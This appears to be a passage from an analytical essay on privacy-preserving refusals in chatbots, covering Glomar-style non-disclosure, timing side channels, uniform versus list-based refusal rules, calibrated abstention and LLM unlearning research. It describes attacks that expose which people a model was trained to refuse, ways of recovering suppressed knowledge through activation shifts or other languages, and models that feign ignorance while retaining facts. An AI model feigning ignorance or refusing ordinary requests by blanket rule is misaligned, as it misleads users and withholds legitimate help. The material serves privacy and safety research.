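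A Glomar response protects people with files only if the agency also gives it for people without them. Suppose the FBI holds files on 1 person in 100. If it gave the response only for those people and said it had no records on anyone else, the response would confirm that a file existed. If it gave the response for everyone, the chance that a given person had a file would stay at 1%. If it admitted having no records on half of the people without files and gave the response for everyone else, the response would raise that chance to about 2%. An inconsistent agency can therefore still protect people fairly well if it often gives the response when it has no file.

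In its training slides, the Department of Justice distinguishes a Glomar response from a categorical denial, which protects what the records contain but not the fact that they exist. It advises officials to consider a Glomar response first when someone asks about a particular third party. The distinction also matters for how a chatbot words its refusals. "I can't share her address" suggests that the model has her address, while "I don't give out private individuals' home addresses" is true whether or not the model has any data on her.

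Login pages face the same problem. If a page replied "no such user" to an unknown name and "wrong password" to a known one, anyone could find out who had an account, which might be sensitive on the site of a clinic or a dating service. Careful developers show the same message in both cases. That may not be enough, because reply times can differ too. Websites check passwords with a deliberately slow calculation, and a site that skips it for unknown names will reply to them faster, so it needs to run the calculation on a dummy password. The sign-up page can also reveal who has an account if it says that an email address is already in use.

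### What has to match besides the wording

A developer may keep a list of names alongside the general rule, for instance because it has promised some people that it will block questions about them. Two mechanisms may then block the same kind of question, and users can compare much more than the wording of the refusals.

| What users can observe | How it could single out a listed person |
|---|---|
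| Response time | A name filter stops the question at once, while the model takes a second or two to write a refusal |
| Type of reply | The filter shows an error and ends the chat, while the model declines politely |
| Breaks in streaming | The reply appears word by word and stops where the name or address would come |
| Language | The model overlooks the rule in Spanish, but the filter still catches the name |
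| Product | The app refuses for everyone, but another product refuses only for people on the list |
| Follow-up questions | After refusing an address, the model will discuss an unlisted person's neighbourhood but not a listed person's |

Even small differences matter if someone can ask repeatedly. Suppose refusals about listed people arrive a tenth of a second sooner on average, and response times vary with a standard deviation of half a second. Nobody could detect the difference from one reply, but it would be clear from the average of 400.

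Refusing more reliably for some people can also reveal that they are on a list. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the questions it should under the general rule, and a name filter raises this to 99% for listed people. One refusal multiplies the odds that someone is listed by only 1.1, but 20 refusals to independent questions multiply them by 6.7. A single answer divides them by 10. The filter therefore protects listed people's addresses better but makes it easier to infer that they are listed. The developer could instead add a second check for everyone in the category, such as a program that looks for home addresses in every draft answer before the user sees it. If the program finds one, the user should get the same refusal after the same delay.

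Follow-up questions are harder to control because users can ask almost anything. Someone might ask whether the model knows the address but won't give it, whether the person lives on Mill Road, or which railway station is nearest. The model should treat all of these as requests for the address. It can refuse them without lying by explaining that it applies the rule to every private individual and won't say whether it knows anything about this one.

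### What the rule costs

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 questions about people. Of these, 4,000 concern private individuals, including 40 about people on the protected list. Under targeted refusal, the chatbot declines only those 40. If it instead refuses all questions about private individuals, it also declines the 3,960 about people who aren't on the list.

The harm to users depends on how many of those other 3,960 questions the model would have answered usefully and accurately. A model without web search has little information about most private individuals. If it could answer 10% of the questions correctly, the rule would block 396 good answers. In the remaining cases, the model would have replied that it had no information, which is no more useful than a refusal, or given a made-up answer, which is worse. With web search, the share of good answers might rise to 60%, and the rule would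 then block 2,376 of them. Many would concern ordinary matters, such as a plumber's opening hours or a lecturer's publications.

The developer can refuse fewer questions by restricting types of information instead of people. A narrower rule might cover only home addresses, health and a few other sensitive subjects. Suppose these subjects come up in 10% of the questions about unlisted private individuals and half of the questions about listed ones.

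| What the system refuses | Questions declined | Declined questions about listed people | Good answers lost without web search | Good answers lost with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about people on the list | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| All questions about private individuals | 4,000 | 40 | 396 | 2,376 |
| Sensitive questions about private individuals | 416 | 20 | 40 | 238 |

*Illustrative figures. The last two columns count only answers about people who are not on the list.*

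The narrower rule blocks about a tenth as many good answers, and the developer would want to withhold some of those anyway, since a stalker could use an accurate home address. But the chatbot now answers 20 of the 40 questions about listed people. That won't satisfy someone who wanted the chatbot to stop discussing them altogether, though it may be enough for someone who only wanted an address kept private.

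### Public figures who ask for a block

A rule against answering questions about private individuals would not have covered most of the people whose names ChatGPT is known to have blocked, who included a mayor, a law professor and a political cartoonist. If a chatbot refuses questions about one mayor but answers them about every other, the refusal is still targeted. It is also easy to spot, because users know that the rule doesn't cover mayors and that accidental refusals about them should be rare.

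Refusing questions about all public figures would make the chatbot nearly useless for news and history. A rule that refuses only certain types of information can cover everyone with fewer refusals. If 10% of the 6,000 questions about public figures in the example ask for sensitive information, extending this rule to public figures adds 600 refusals. It also removes the need to decide who is private, so a politician can have a home address kept out of the chatbot's answers without being on a list.

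This still doesn't help someone like the law professor Jonathan Turley, who complained about an invented accusation of harassment. A ban on discussing any accusation against anyone would cover his case but also stop the chatbot from mentioning a minister's conviction for fraud. A better rule might allow the model to repeat an accusation only if it can link to a published source. The newspaper article that ChatGPT cited against Turley did not exist, so the accusation would have failed this test when ChatGPT first invented it. Outsiders could roughly predict such refusals by searching for a source themselves.

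The hardest case is a public figure who wants a true and published fact left out, such as an old conviction. The developer can reject the request, or grant it and accept that a refusal may reveal that the request was made. The harm depends on what the person has already made public. Turley had written publicly about the false accusation, but someone who made a request quietly could be harmed more.

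### Whether broader refusals protect anyone

Au and colleagues warn that refusing more broadly is not a sufficient defence by itself, because it makes the model less useful and may still leave a detectable boundary. Their warning concerns refusals that spread outwards from a target during training, rather than uniform refusal across a public category. Their models refused questions about neighbouring pairs of companies because the developer had targeted one particular pair. With a different target, the extra refusals would have been somewhere else.

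Under a uniform rule, the developer could add any name to the list or remove it without changing any refusals. An outsider who works out which people the model refuses questions about will learn only how the category is defined, which the developer can publish anyway.

The list must also not influence the choice of category. If a chatbot starts refusing questions about all dentists in a small town a week after one of them complained, outsiders can narrow the complainant down to a handful of people. Training may also cause a problem if a developer teaches the model a general rule using examples about listed people, because the model may then refuse questions about them more reliably than questions about others. Using invented names, or names drawn at random from the whole category, would avoid this.

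Au and colleagues did not test a uniform rule, so the case for it is theoretical. They suggest that their search belongs to a wider class of attacks that could reveal whatever a developer has trained a model to avoid or treat differently. If the developer has trained it to refuse questions about everyone in a public category, the attack would reveal only that category, which is already known.

### The rules developers publish

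OpenAI's published rule resembles the design based on types of information. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec instructed models not to give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available online. Neither users nor the companies that build on the models could override this. For public figures, models could provide generally public information that was unlikely to cause harm. In one example, a user in Toronto asks how to reach the mayor. The model should give the mayor's office number but refuse to give a personal number.

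OpenAI also counted unnecessary refusals as violations. A model would break the rules by refusing to provide the mayor's office number or to list estate agents in a Texas town. If a user asked for the home addresses and credit card details of everyone at a company in order to propose a partnership, the model should withhold them but still help the user make contact. It should also extract names and phone numbers from an alumni directory the user has uploaded, since the user already has them. Refusing every question about private individuals would therefore have conflicted with OpenAI's rules.

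OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it is organised around five values, including harm minimisation and honesty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with an earlier version and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. In explaining the purpose of the rules that nobody can override, the new version puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information.

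The new version also has a section on how models should use what they remember about users. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) highlights the section's principle of "contextual integrity", that information suitable for one setting may not be suitable for another. If a user has told ChatGPT that she is pregnant, a message it drafts to her colleagues must not reveal this. The principle protects people who aren't on any list, but it requires the model to judge each situation.

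That reliance on judgement makes refusals harder to predict. The October 2025 version already left it partly to context whether information counted as private, and OpenAI now wants models to use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation. A model might treat a question about someone as more sensitive because of its training data about them, and its refusal would then depend on that data again. More examples of difficult cases would help outsiders predict refusals, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers. Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's Claude Constitution, which emphasises character and virtue. Such guidance probably makes a particular refusal even harder for outsiders to predict.

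The published rules also don't account for every refusal. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec said that OpenAI may block specific requests to prevent misuse, using measures the Spec doesn't cover. OpenAI also accepts removal requests from individuals. A user who gets an unexpected refusal therefore can't be sure whether the model applied a general rule or a separate system blocked that name.

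Models don't always follow the general rules either. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, as KIberblick points out, but this doesn't show how often they break the rule on personal information. The assistants in the MemArena tests almost never refused to reveal a private record, although they had no explicit rules about individual facts. Frequent lapses would expose personal information, but they would reveal who is on a list only if they were more common for some people than for others. A developer could check this by asking the same questions about listed people and similar unlisted people, but outsiders can't do so without the list.

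## Abstaining according to what the model knows

A uniform rule also withholds harmless answers. To keep those answers, a developer could instead have the chatbot reply "I don't know" to questions about listed people, as it does for many private individuals it holds no data on. An outsider may then conclude that the model holds no data on the listed people either.

This requires a model that usually abstains instead of guessing when it lacks the answer. Under calibrated abstention, a system answers only when its estimated chance of being right is above a threshold. The estimate is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that answers it rates at 70% are right about 70% of the time.

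### The threshold and how models learn it

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, build the threshold into a scoring rule. With a threshold of τ, a correct answer earns 1 − τ points, a wrong answer loses τ points and "I don't know" scores 0. If c is the chance that the model's answer is correct, answering has an expected score of

c × (1 − τ) − (1 − c) × τ = c − τ

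The model therefore scores better by answering when c is above τ and abstaining when c is below it. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating an equivalent rule in the instructions of the tests that developers already use. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses τ/(1 − τ) points, or 9 points when the threshold τ is 0.9. Tests that give wrong answers and abstentions the same score reward guessing, because a guess might be right.

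Developers can teach a model to abstain by finding which questions it gets wrong and training it to express uncertainty about those. They can also use reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Or they can leave the model unchanged and train a separate selector that controls whether the user sees the model's answer.

Terven and colleagues tried reinforcement learning and a selector on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. For comparison, they also asked the original model whether its answer was true, and converted its preference between "True" and "False" into a calibrated probability. They trained the selector on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. On TriviaQA, it raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate on those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Reinforcement learning gave no consistent improvement.

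On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector scored worse than a system that always abstains. Its probability estimates came from trivia questions and did not transfer well. They might also transfer poorly to questions about private individuals, which neither test was designed to cover.

Models also abstain without being given a confidence threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B became more likely to abstain than to answer when its confidence fell below about 39%. The change was gradual, so the model still answered some questions below that level and abstained on some above it.

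### Signals for familiar names

Whether a model declines to answer depends partly on whether it recognises the name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into many simpler signals.

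Some signals were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. "LeBron James" activated a signal for known names, while the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated one for unknown names. The same signals worked for all four kinds of name. Songs released after the models' training data ended also tended to register as unknown.

When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name signal in the smallest model, it refused almost every question about unknown names, and in one example it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the known-name signal, the model made up facts about Wilson Brown instead of declining. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The researchers found the signals in a version of Gemma without chat training, but the same signals also influenced refusals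 in the chat version. Chat training probably uses the model's existing ability to recognise names.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, appears to decline by default. Signals for "can't answer" are active whenever a user asks a question, and a familiar name such as "Michael Jordan" suppresses them, so the model names his sport. "Michael Batkin" is an unknown name, so the signals stay active and the model replies that it can't find a record of such a sports figure. Artificially activating the signals for a known answer makes the model name an apparently random sport for Batkin.

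The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named one he did not write. The mechanism also does not fully explain what makes the model answer or decline, because activating the signals for unknown names was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan.

Models also answer when their internal signals favour abstaining. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models questions that had no definite answer, or whose answer was missing from the supplied text. They measured whether each model leaned towards answering or abstaining before it wrote its first word. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% to 41%. Components in the earlier layers favoured answering, and components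 in the later layers often counteracted this too weakly. A small classifier using these components' activations chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did.

A model may therefore still invent an answer about a person it knows nothing about. Better abstention would prevent many of these answers, along with some of the complaints that get names added to a refusal list. A well-calibrated model would have told the man in Norway "I don't know" instead of inventing a murder conviction for him.

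### The answers reveal what the model has learned

Calibrated abstention does not hide whether a person appears in the training data. A well-calibrated model answers questions about people it has learned about and abstains on the rest, so an answer is evidence that the data included that person.

Suppose the training data covers 30% of the people in some group. The model answers a question correctly for 40% of the people in the data and abstains for the other 60%. For people not in the data, it guesses correctly about 1% of the time and abstains 95% of the time. A correct answer raises the chance that a person is in the training data from 30% to about 94%. Abstaining lowers it only to about 21%, because the model failed to learn much of what the data contained.

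Better calibration makes an answer more revealing. An outsider normally has to know the truth to tell whether a model knows an answer or made it up. But if a calibrated model answers only when its confidence is above 0.9, more than nine in ten of its answers are right, so the outsider can treat an answer, without checking it, as evidence that the model holds data on the person.

Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, measured what 15 models had learned about 200 people. The method compares the probability of a true statement, such as one giving a person's occupation, with that of similar statements containing other values. A fact counts as learned if the true statement ranks first after adjustments for the wording and for similar names. The models had generally learned more about people with a larger presence on the web, and larger models had learned more than smaller ones.

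### Three people and three kinds of reply

Suppose an outsider asks a chatbot about Ana, Ben and Cleo. The model has learned about Ana and Ben but not Cleo, and only Ana is on the protected list. The developer could make the chatbot respond to questions about Ana with a distinct privacy refusal, the same "I don't know" that it gives about Cleo, or an invented answer.

| Person | Distinct privacy refusal | Shared "I don't know" | Invented answer |
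|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: listed, known to the model | Privacy refusal: she is on the list | "I don't know": she is either listed or unknown to the model | False answer: the outsider learns nothing without knowing the truth |
| Ben: not listed, known to the model | Correct answer: he is not listed, and the model learned about him | Correct answer: he is not listed, and the model learned about him | Correct answer: the same, but only if the outsider can check it |
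| Cleo: not listed, unknown to the model | "I don't know": she is not listed, and the model probably learned little about her | "I don't know": she is either listed or unknown to the model | False answer: the outsider learns nothing without knowing the truth |

*The table assumes that the system makes no errors, that the outsider has no other information about the three, and that in the last column the model invents answers about unknown people too.*

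The distinct refusal singles out Ana. If the developer drew the list from the training data, the refusal also reveals that she was in that data. If the model says "I don't know" about both Ana and Cleo, the outsider can't tell them apart. Under every design, the model's answers about Ben reveal that he was in the training data, although an outsider who can't check those answers learns less if the model also invents answers.

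Invented answers hide the most from someone who doesn't know the truth, though someone who does can still tell Ben apart from the other two. This extra concealment requires the chatbot to make false statements about both women, and false statements have already led several people to complain about ChatGPT.

### Whom a shared "I don't know" can hide

A selector would make the shared reply easy to build. The developer could have it treat the model's chance of being right as zero for any question about a listed person, so that it produces the same "I don't know" for Ana and Cleo.

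Whether this protects Ana depends on how often the model abstains on questions about comparable unlisted people. Suppose it replies "I don't know" to 98% of questions about listed people. If Ana is obscure, and the model gives that reply to 95% of questions about similar unlisted people, each "I don't know" about her multiplies the odds that she is listed by only 1.03. Even 20 such replies to independent questions would not double the odds. If Ana is a government minister, and the model abstains on only 2% of questions about unlisted ministers, a single "I don't know" multiplies the odds by 49.

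Most people who want a block are probably closer to the obscure end. According to Staufer, private individuals make 84% of the requests Google receives to remove links from searches for a name. But as models grow, there are fewer people they can plausibly not know. A small model may not know a local journalist, but a much larger one that discusses all her colleagues ought to. Outsiders can estimate what a model should know by checking how much about a person is on the web, or by asking other chatbots of a similar size. They can also compare a model's answers with ones saved from an older version to see whether it has switched to "I don't know".

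The shared reply gives less protection against people who can see more than the model's text. Those with access to probabilities can run Staufer's comparison and may find that the model still ranks the true fact first. Some interfaces don't display probabilities but reveal enough for users to reconstruct them. An outsider with the weights could check whether a known-name signal is active when the model says "I don't know". Ferrando and colleagues did not study models trained to hide particular people, so it is unclear whether the signal would survive that training.

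### How well LUNAR hid its targets

LUNAR comes close to this design because it makes the model process questions in the forget set the way it processes questions it can't answer. Au and colleagues ran Targeted Active Search, their black-box search for refusals, on models altered with LUNAR, DPO and NPO.

| Method | Forgotten prompts recovered | Reconstructed prompts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
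| LUNAR | 78% | 80% |
| NPO | 94% | 53% |
| DPO | 97% | 59% |

*Averages over three benchmarks, each with one target.*

The search recovered fewer of the forgotten prompts with LUNAR than with DPO or NPO, but a larger share of the prompts it reconstructed were correct. Au and colleagues attribute this to LUNAR refusing a narrower range of questions. DPO and NPO caused refusals on more questions, so the search recovered nearly all the forgotten prompts along with many that the developer had not targeted. LUNAR's recovery rate ranged from 67% on TOFU to 92% on PISTOL.

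LUNAR is also the reason the search found the target in only half of its TOFU runs on Gemma 7B with the original question wordings. According to Au and colleagues, LUNAR made Gemma refuse questions about the target in the same way as other questions it could not answer. Their figures are consistent with three failures in six runs, which is a small sample. With simplified question templates, the success rate returned to 100%, so LUNAR had hidden the target only from an attacker who prepared the questions less carefully.

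These experiments were a hard test for any method that imitates ignorance, because the model had learned about every candidate. If the candidates had included thousands of people it had never learned about, the same replies might not have stood out.

#### Varying the wording

A developer might also try to disguise refusals by varying their wording. The search would probably still detect most of them, because it also scores their meaning. Au and colleagues did not test this defence.

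Matching the wording of the model's replies removes only some of the evidence that a person is listed. Suppose the model replies "I have no record of that person" to 30% of questions about listed people and 10% of questions about unknown people. Each such reply triples the odds that the person is listed. The developer can remove this clue by having the model use the same mixture of phrases for both groups. An outsider can still see that the model did not answer, so matched wording can hide Ana among people like Cleo, but not among people like Ben.

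### When "I don't know" is untrue

If the model has learned where Ana works, replying "I don't know" misleads the user, who may conclude that the model holds no data about her. Ana could draw the same conclusion if she were checking whether the developer had removed her data.

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, define honesty for a model after unlearning. The model should keep its other knowledge and express it faithfully, and it should consistently acknowledge that it can't answer questions about the removed material. They count it as dishonest for the model to reproduce the removed information, to invent a substitute for it, or to refuse once and then answer when the user asks again.

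Their main measure is the rejection rate, the share of questions about removed material that the model refuses or answers with a statement of uncertainty. They then ask a follow-up question and count how many refusals the model maintains. If a model refuses 80% of the questions at first and maintains half of those refusals, it scores 40% after two rounds.

The researchers also add "I don't know" as an option to multiple-choice questions. To check that a model chooses it for its meaning, they replace it with an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California". Some models that often chose "I don't know" did so only because of its position in the list. When the researchers shuffled the options, the rate at which these models chose it dropped towards chance.

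Gu and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods, mainly on hazardous biological knowledge, and none met all their standards. Models trained with one method to reply "I don't know" refused often but still answered many multiple-choice questions correctly, so the knowledge was still there. Gu and colleagues call this masked knowledge, in contrast to honest ignorance. Their own method, ReVa, takes a model whose internal representation of the unwanted material has already been scrambled and trains it to acknowledge that it lacks the knowledge. Its rejection rate after two rounds was nearly double that of the next-best method.

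By this standard, a shared "I don't know" is honest about Ana only if the developer has removed what the model learned about her. Training a model to give that reply does not ensure that the knowledge is gone. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught two models facts about TOFU's fictional authors and then used DPO to make them prefer "I don't know" for some of those authors. They compared the models' activations before and after this training and found a direction in which the training had shifted them. Shifting the activations back recovered 50% of the suppressed knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model.

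In some cases, a model trained to refuse still answered when asked in another language. A Qwen model that had learned the facts in German scored 90 on German questions before refusal training. Its score fell to 49 after refusal training in English and to 4 after refusal training in German.

The developer can keep the reply the same for everybody without making it false. "I can't give you an answer about this person" is true whether the model lacks the information or is withholding it, much like a response that neither confirms nor denies that a file exists. Gu and colleagues' rejection rate counts explicit refusals as well as statements of uncertainty, so this wording doesn't have to lower a model's score. However, people asking about Cleo would no longer learn that the model knows nothing about her.

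### Benchmarks that reward a visible refusal

Several recent measures of unlearning give a higher score to a model that treats forgotten people differently from others, which is the difference an outsider looks for. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, used fictional people with photographs and biographies to test models that process both images and text. They want the model to abstain on nearly every question about forgotten people and on almost none about the others. This means a p close to 1 and a q close to 0, the conditions under which a refusal reveals most about who is on the list.

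Another of their conditions does favour concealment. When the model chooses among several answers, the forgotten one should rank neither first nor last, because an answer that always ranked last would be as easy to pick out as one that always ranked first.

*Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?* (Jin, Han and Kim, 2026) goes further and rewards refusals that fit the subject. Its context-aware refusal rate is the share of replies that match the refusal expected for each forgotten category, so generic refusals lower the rate. The paper tests this on categories such as weapons and violence. If a developer applied the same measure to personal information, an outsider who received a refusal tailored to health questions would learn that somebody wanted a health matter hidden.

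Shen and colleagues also reward explicit refusals when they score LUNAR. They chose which layer to alter partly by checking that the model's replies did not cite unrelated reasons, such as harm. Avoiding such reasons makes a refusal easier to mistake for real ignorance, but a clear admission of ignorance can still distinguish the altered model from a retrained one, which may guess instead.

For hazardous knowledge, a developer has little reason to hide what it removed, and users benefit from a clear refusal. But when the forget set contains private people, a clear refusal can reveal who is in it. Measures that compare only forgotten and retained material can't detect this problem, because a model scores well on them by treating the two differently. A test of concealment would also need questions about people the model had never learned about. A model would pass if outsiders could not tell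 its replies about those people from its replies about people in the forget set.
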